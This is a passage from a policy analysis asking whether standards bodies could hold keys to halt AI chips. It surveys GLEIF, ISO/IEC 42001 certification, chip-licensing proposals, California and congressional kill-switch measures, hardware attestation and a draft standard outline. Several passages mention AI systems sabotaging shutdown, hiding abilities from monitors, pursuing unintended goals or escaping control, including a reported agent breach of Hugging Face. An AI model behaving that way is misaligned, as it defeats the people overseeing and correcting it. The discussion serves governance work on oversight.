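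Each credential refers back to the one that authorized it and must fail verification if any earlier credential in the chain is revoked. GLEIF could therefore invalidate the credentials of thousands of companies by revoking one issuer's credential, so it allows a grace period.

### Does GLEIF prove that standards bodies could hold keys?

Supporters of ISO as a signer could point to GLEIF, an independent Swiss foundation that operates across borders and is supervised by regulators from many countries. An ISO standard defines the LEI code, and GLEIF holds the keys. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million active LEIs. The digital version of the LEI is much newer, but GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* records that six issuers joined that year.

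This is good evidence that an international non-profit can look after signing keys, but poor evidence that a standards body can, because GLEIF is not one. The FSB founded it after asking ISO to give up any say over who issued the codes. When governments cared about the result, they kept ISO as the author of the standard and gave their own regulators the final say. They would have far more reason to do the same with a key that could halt AI chips.

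GLEIF's keys also cannot halt anything. If GLEIF revoked a company's credentials, the company's factories and computers would keep running. A bank that checked the credentials would see that they had failed and decide what to do. EU rules do stop investment firms from trading for companies that lack a required LEI, but EU lawmakers wrote those rules and investment firms have to apply them. Many companies also let their LEIs lapse. The renewal rate in mid-2026 was only 57.1%.

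GLEIF has also never had to meet a weekly deadline. Its credentials stay valid until someone revokes them, so its key holders could do nothing for a month without causing much trouble, whereas a chip would stop working if its signer did nothing for that long.

An engineer could design a chip to run only while its owner had a valid credential from GLEIF's system. Revoking the credential would then stop the chip, and GLEIF would become a key holder without changing its cryptography. It would also face new pressures, as companies sued and governments demanded exemptions. The regulators' committee could overrule GLEIF, because the committee can take back any power it has delegated. The FSB wanted that committee to decide by consensus where possible, so it could deadlock as SC 42 could.

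### Who certifies the certifiers

SC 42 took about four years to produce the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and private firms such as the certification body BSI then began checking whether companies follow it. In December 2024 the Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie, recognized BSI as competent to certify to the standard, according to BSI (2024). BSI is also Britain's national body in ISO, so it both helps decide what the standard requires and sells certificates for it.

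Certification started before the rules for certifiers were ready. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that audit AI management systems, until July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifying all kinds of management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors needed specific competence criteria because this was a new market. The first certifiers and their accreditors had to rely on the general rules and any drafts they could get.

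If ISO and IEC wrote a standard for chip authorizations in the same order, signers might start work before anyone had agreed on what they needed to know. A mistaken signature could let a dangerous system keep running, whereas a mistake in an early management certificate is easy to correct at the next audit.

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to establish because ISO's survey for 2024 covered 16 other standards but not this one. The survey counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard (ISO, 2025). Companies have been keen to announce their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. KPMG (2025) said its international organization had been certified, following its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. KPMG's Swiss firm also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification to others (KPMG, *ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, 2026).

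### Suspending a certificate

Certification firms follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 when they suspend a certificate. Under the 2015 edition, the process has four main steps:

1. The firm finds a problem, either at a regular audit, which must happen at least once a calendar year, or at a short-notice visit after a complaint.
2. It tells the company what is wrong and sets a time limit for putting it right.
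3. It suspends the certificate if the company has failed the requirements persistently or seriously, or has refused to allow an audit. The company must then stop advertising the certificate. A company can also ask for a suspension itself.
4. It restores the certificate if the company fixes the problem in time. Otherwise it withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months.

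None of these steps requires a vote by countries. A firm that found a serious failure could probably suspend the certificate within a week, faster than SC 42 could act on anything controversial. Most failures take much longer to discover. AWS had its first follow-up audit in November 2025, a year after announcing its certificate, and the auditors found no problems.

A certifier can suspend a certificate quickly, but doing so has little effect. AWS's certificate covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. If the certifier suspended it, some customers might leave and others might have contracts that require the certificate, but Bedrock and its chips would keep running. An accreditation body can do no more than withdraw its approval from a certifier.

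Certification firms would have little independence from industry if they held a chip key, because the companies they examine pay them. A firm that often withheld signatures would lose customers to one that didn't. Accreditation gives certifiers a reputation to protect, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The certificate is also based on an audit of how a company manages its AI work, and a company could manage that work well and still build a model that tries to escape its control. The signers would need to know whether such a model existed that week, and they would learn very little about that from an annual audit of management procedures.

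### IEEE's own AI certificate

Unlike ISO, IEEE sponsors a certificate for AI. Its CertifAIEd programme lets organizations show that their AI systems meet ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It also certifies professionals. IEEE runs CertifAIEd through its conformity assessment programme, which has similar schemes for online age checks and the cybersecurity of medical devices.

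IEEE's CertifAIEd is the closest thing to a weekly signature that any of these standards bodies offers. IEEE sets the criteria and puts its name on the certificate, so it has accepted that a standards body can publicly approve particular AI systems, which ISO avoids doing. A programme with its own staff and assessors could also act faster than a committee, if IEEE gave it the power.

Certification is voluntary, though, and the systems it covers would run just as well without it, so nobody has had much reason to fight a refusal in court. If someone did, *Hydrolevel* suggests that IEEE could be liable for its assessors' decisions.

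## What recent chip and shutdown proposals ask of standards bodies

Since 2024, researchers and legislators have proposed several schemes for switching off AI chips or systems, which IEEE's AI certificate cannot do. Some would be built into chips and others written into law. Each scheme needs someone to write criteria, such as which chips or AI systems it covers and how to test the switch, and someone to decide when to use it. A few give standards bodies a share in writing the criteria, but none lets a standards body decide when to use the switch.

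### Licences for chips

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would let the chip run only if the chip's firmware was up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was current. The chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

CNAS was mainly thinking of export controls. A licence might lapse because the owner had smuggled the chip or refused a legally required check. An official with sales records could often answer such questions about one owner's conduct in a day. A worldwide halt depends on a judgement about AI itself, which sales records can't settle.

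The US government would set the criteria. CNAS wanted the White House to create a NIST-led working group to get these mechanisms into every export-controlled data-centre chip. The Commerce Department would list the security features each export market required, and NIST would publish technical standards and reference implementations (working examples that companies can copy). Experts from industry and universities would advise.

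Other countries would join through diplomacy. CNAS named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and argued that few governments needed to agree because a few allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. It hoped that the chips would let policymakers think beyond "slow and complex structures" such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. This plan does not need the main advantage of ISO and IEC, which is that China already votes there. CNAS later suggested that NIST work with IEEE, but even that would only have added IEEE as a co-author.

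Al Ramiah and colleagues designed their "pause button" to stop training runs above a set amount of computation. They chose this measure because tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures nobody has thought of, whereas anyone with the right records can count operations. They cite 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible ceiling for one training run, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second as a possible limit for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that limit would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours.

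The ceiling would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly and that regulators have the power to change it quickly. The European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. The panel could use a broad set of ability tests to choose the new number. If a new model matched the previous best with a quarter of the computation, a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> might fall to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

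A standards committee could write most of that rule, including which tests to use and how to count operations, but it could not keep the computation ceiling current. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a ceiling set at the start of a three-year project would be eight times too high when the standard was published. The committee would have to leave the number out and let a faster body publish it.

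### Shutdown orders from California and Congress

In 2026 American politicians considered an emergency stop for companies' AI systems rather than for chips. On 18 September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which required a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency was to consider a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. An independent verification organization, a private body approved by the state, would test the switch on an ongoing basis.

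Verification organizations would also check the safety reports that AI companies have to file, using standards that a verification organization had itself "determined to be adequate". A firm that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 has to use the standard as the committee wrote it, but the Californian verifiers could also choose the standard. This would give companies an incentive to look for a verifier that uses a less demanding one.

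The recommendations that followed the deadline removed much of this choice. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, the governor's office proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article published by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state's standards would refer to national and international ones, so they might cite ISO and IEC standards.

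The expert panel also worried about who pays the verifiers. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organization METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The panel therefore suggested that the state license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning verifiers to companies itself. A scheme in which certifiers advise a key holder could also assign them, so that companies couldn't hire more lenient ones.

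None of this is in force. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the verification law would have created a state commission to write two sets of auditing standards, one for legal minimums and a tougher one for best practice. There is no such commission in the governor's order.

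The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would have the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, define which companies the law covers, require them to keep a working off-switch, publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and order shutdowns. The bill mentions no outside standards body. The rule requiring an off-switch is due 90 days after the law passes and the voluntary standards after 180, so companies might have to build the switch three months before the department publishes the standards.

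The department could order a company to act once it had found, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that one of these things had happened outside a test:

- A covered AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
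- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is so broad that, read literally, it might cover a customer-service agent that issued refunds without approval. A standards committee would probably argue over the wording for months. Congress can leave it vague because the order must be "proportionate" and a court can review the order.

The appeal procedure is much faster than anything ISO or IEC has. If the department issued an order on Monday 7 December 2026, the company would have until Wednesday to ask it to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would then have five days to answer. If it had not answered by 14 December, the request would count as refused, and the company would have until 5 February 2027 to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Appeals against an SC 42 decision could last 44 weeks or more. The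 bill also settles the question that the ISO/IEC rules leave open, because the shutdown stays in place if officials do not act.

The bill's criteria exclude systems that a company does not offer to others, and incidents that occur during testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied. The drafters could not have planned for the case, because the text is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure. At the end of November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the end of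 the current Congress.

Two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

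The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Without approval, the model could not be released, just as a chip that needs a weekly signature would stay off without one. But a regulator's indecision would delay only one product, which makes this default much easier to accept than it is for chips.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. That is also the shortest time Roberts and Ziosi report for developing an ISO standard, so a committee that began when the law passed and met no serious objection might finish just in time.

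### Emergency shutdown in chemical plants

Standards bodies have experience with emergency stops in industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems automatically halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. IEC publishes the main international standard for these systems, IEC 61511.

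IEC 61511 tells engineers how to design, test and maintain a shutdown system that is reliable enough to meet a risk target, but the plant's owner chooses that target, often under limits that a regulator has set. Suppose a refinery vessel would burst about once in ten years without a shutdown system, and the owner decides that once in 10,000 years is tolerable. The system then has to cut the risk by a factor of 1,000, so it may fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it.

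When the gauge shows that the pressure has passed a limit people agreed on years earlier, the system closes a valve without a vote. A key holder with a similar gauge for AI could let a computer sign or refuse, and would easily pass the speed test. No such gauge exists. The best available substitute, the amount of computation in a training run, measures only one contributor to the danger.

Feldgoise and colleagues also show that, before giving an order, an official needs to know where an incident is coming from, which off-switch would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to confirm afterwards that it worked. Possible off-switches range from a single user's account or a network connection up to a chip or a whole data centre. Each has an owner who can operate it, and that owner may not be the company that built the AI system.

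Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial chatbot. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may take several broad measures at once. Three weekly signatures offer only the broadest measure, so they suit cases in which nobody can find the source. Standards bodies could help with the narrower measures by agreeing on a common format for shutdown requests, or on what proof an operator should return after carrying one out. This is close to the work they already do.

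### Which parts exist

A standards committee can work most easily with technology that has already been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, several of which are relevant to halting chips. It labels a mechanism "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Main difficulty |
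|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Deployable now | Takes many people and cannot run continuously |
| Cloud companies refusing customers | Deployable now | Does not reach companies that own their chips |
| Locating a chip by timing its replies | Near-term in software | Needs dozens of trusted servers around the world |
| A chip proving its state remotely | Near-term for ordinary commercial use, R&D against determined attackers | Attackers may have the chip in their hands |
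| Counting a chip's operations | Requires R&D | Existing counters were made for finding faults, and software can reach them |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Requires R&D | New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones |
| Joint approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed response when one party fails to answer |

The last row describes the part of Buterin's scheme that would give standards bodies a role. The paper's open questions are how to manage the keys, who chooses the signers, what happens when a signer does not respond, and how much delay the approval adds. Only key management and delay are engineering problems. The paper also separately rates remote shutdown as politically speculative, since many governments would refuse to let outsiders hold that power over their computers.

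Some of the technology is more ordinary than the ratings suggest. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, and researchers at RAND have described a similar scheme in which an AI chip falls to 1% of its normal speed when its licence runs out. That 99% cut would reach the top of Buterin's range. However, Intel's customers want the licence to work, while the owner of a halted data centre would look for a way around it.

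The slow pace of writing standards matters less here than anywhere else in the scheme. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. A committee that started now and took three years to write a standard would probably finish while the chips were still in development or just coming into use.

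### Standards for chips that prove their own state

Part of that standard already exists. Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer what software it is running. The best-known device that does this is the Trusted Platform Module, a small security component in most modern PCs. CNAS mentions that online games use it to catch cheats. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium of technology companies, wrote the module's specification, which ISO and IEC also publish through JTC 1 as ISO/IEC 11889.

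The module works roughly like this:

1. As the computer starts, each piece of software takes a digital fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and sends the fingerprint to the module.
2. The module combines the fingerprint with the value it already holds. If $R$ is the old value, $m$ the fingerprint and $H$ a function that scrambles data irreversibly, the new value is $H(R \,\|\, m)$, where the bars mean that one follows the other. Software can add to the value but cannot set it, so the final result depends on everything that ran and in what order.
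3. A distant computer sends a random number.
4. The module signs the random number and its stored value with a secret key that never leaves it.
5. The distant computer checks the signature and compares the value with a list of known good ones. The random number shows that the answer is fresh.

DMTF, another industry consortium, sets standards for how components inside a machine communicate. Its Security Protocol and Data Model lets a main processor request a graphics chip's certificate and a signed record of the chip's firmware before sending it data. Nvidia's H100 uses this protocol.

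In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published RFC 9334, a general architecture for attestation. In it, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier evaluates the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. For example, a hospital might let a laptop onto its network only if a verifier reports that the laptop has the latest security update. The RFC specifies the roles and the flow of messages, but the hospital decides which updates matter and what to do with a laptop that fails.

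They left the judgement to someone else because no committee could make it for every hospital. That choice also makes it less worrying that technology companies run the Trusted Computing Group and DMTF and employ many IETF participants, since a firm gains little by slanting a message format that anyone can inspect.

For a halt, attestation would be most useful to inspectors, who could use it to verify that a data centre's chips were running unmodified firmware with the signature check switched on. The message that keeps a chip running has to be verified by the chip itself. The IETF's work on firmware updates for small connected devices is a closer model for this. In its 2022 description of what an update message should contain, the device checks the signature and the version number, and it needs a trustworthy clock to enforce an expiry date, as a chip in the weekly scheme would.

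### An outline of a standard for chip authorizations

If JTC 1 took on a project called "Authorization messages for AI accelerators", the standard would need at least eight clauses, and most would mix engineering with choices that engineers have no special right to make.

| Clause | Mainly | What engineers could settle | What is a political judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Both | How to measure a chip's speed | The speed above which a chip needs signatures |
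| Message format | Technical | Fields, signature methods, replacing a key | Whether a message can name a country or owner |
| Expiry | Both | How the chip keeps time, and the margin for error | How long an authorization lasts |
| Evidence for withholding | Political | How to run and record a test | Which findings justify a halt |
| Quorum | Political | How the chip counts signatures | Who signs, and how many must |
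| Tests | Technical | How many chips to test, and how | How many failures to accept, and which attackers to resist |
| Logs | Both | A record that nobody can alter unnoticed | Who may read the reasons for a decision |
| Appeals | Political | How to file one, and what to attach | Who hears it, and whether chips stay off meanwhile |

#### Covered chips and message format

An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. If the standard covered chips at or above that speed, a manufacturer could sell an exempt chip that was 10% slower, and a customer who wanted a cluster of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would buy about 111,000 chips instead of 100,000. After the United States limited Nvidia's exports to China in October 2022, the company sold versions that fell just under the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules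 a year later. As with the ceiling on training runs, a committee would do better to define the measurement and let someone else publish the limit.

The message might contain a week number, a start and end date, the names of the three signers' current keys, and three signatures. A signature using ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme that NIST standardized in 2024, takes about 3.3 kilobytes at the middle security level, so the whole message would be about 10 kilobytes, smaller than a typical photograph.

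Adding an optional "scope" field to the format would fundamentally change the scheme, because signers could then approve chips in one country or company and refuse the rest. Buterin's single worldwide message rules out such exceptions. Engineers might well ask for the field, since a targeted stop does less damage, and Feldgoise and colleagues give good reasons for preferring the least disruptive measure. A working group of cryptographers could quickly decide whether to include it without noticing that the decision was political.

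The quorum clause has a similar problem. Three bodies could jointly produce a single "threshold" signature, which would save the chip some work. But if no signature appeared one week, its absence would not show outsiders which body had refused. Three separate signatures would need a little more circuitry but would show who had withheld approval.

#### Tests

To check that chips stop when their authorizations expire, a laboratory could pick some at random and let their authorizations lapse. If 1% of all covered chips would keep running, the chance that all the chips in a sample of $n$ stop is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at 299 chips. If all 299 stopped, the laboratory would therefore have 95% confidence that the true failure rate was under 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was under 0.1% would take 2,995 chips.

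Statisticians can supply those numbers, but they cannot say whether 1% is good enough. If a million chips were covered, 1% would mean that 10,000 might keep running during a halt. Resistance to tampering raises the same kind of question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends tamper-evident chips, which show visible traces of interference, over trying to make tampering impossible. This works where inspectors can visit regularly, so the clause depends on governments letting them in.

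#### Evidence for withholding

The committee could list incidents, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. Its members could then agree on definitions and a reporting format, and signers could act quickly once an incident met the definition. But the Act lets officials respond to incidents that have already happened. Buterin wants a pause before a catastrophe, when the evidence is a worrying test result or a warning from inside a company.

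The alternative is to name a level of risk, but countries could disagree on that level even if they agreed on the facts. Suppose a year's halt costs $5 trillion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $H$ trillion, the halt is worth it when the probability of catastrophe exceeds $5/H$. A government that puts the damage at $100 trillion should want a halt when the risk exceeds 5%, while one that puts it at $20 trillion should wait until the risk exceeds 25%. If experts agreed on a risk of 10%, the two governments' delegates would vote in opposite ways, and neither would be making a technical mistake. ISO/IEC counts a vote against a draft only if it comes with technical comments, which would push delegates to present the dispute as one about test methods.

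#### Logs and appeals

A log could record each signature, each refusal and the evidence behind it, in a form that makes later changes obvious. Deciding how much of the log to publish is harder. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would have to report every shutdown order to Congress, but information companies submitted in confidence would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. A key holder could similarly publish who refused and on which ground, but keep private any test results that might help an attacker. Current JTC 1 rules, which stop participants from revealing the positions of others, would have to change first.

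The committee could also copy the Act's appeal timetable almost word for word and keep the chips off during the appeal. It could not copy the next step, a federal court, because ISO has no court of its own and Chinese and American cloud companies would not accept rulings from each other's governments. Governments would have to agree on a tribunal before the clause could take effect.

Much of the standard could leave values for others to set, as IEC 61511 does with tolerable risk. A treaty or a regulator could supply the chip speed, the length of an authorization, the acceptable failure rate and the names of the signers, and change them without waiting for a new edition. The evidence clause is harder to treat this way because, even if governments agreed on a probability in advance, someone would still have to estimate from an incomplete warning whether the danger had reached it.
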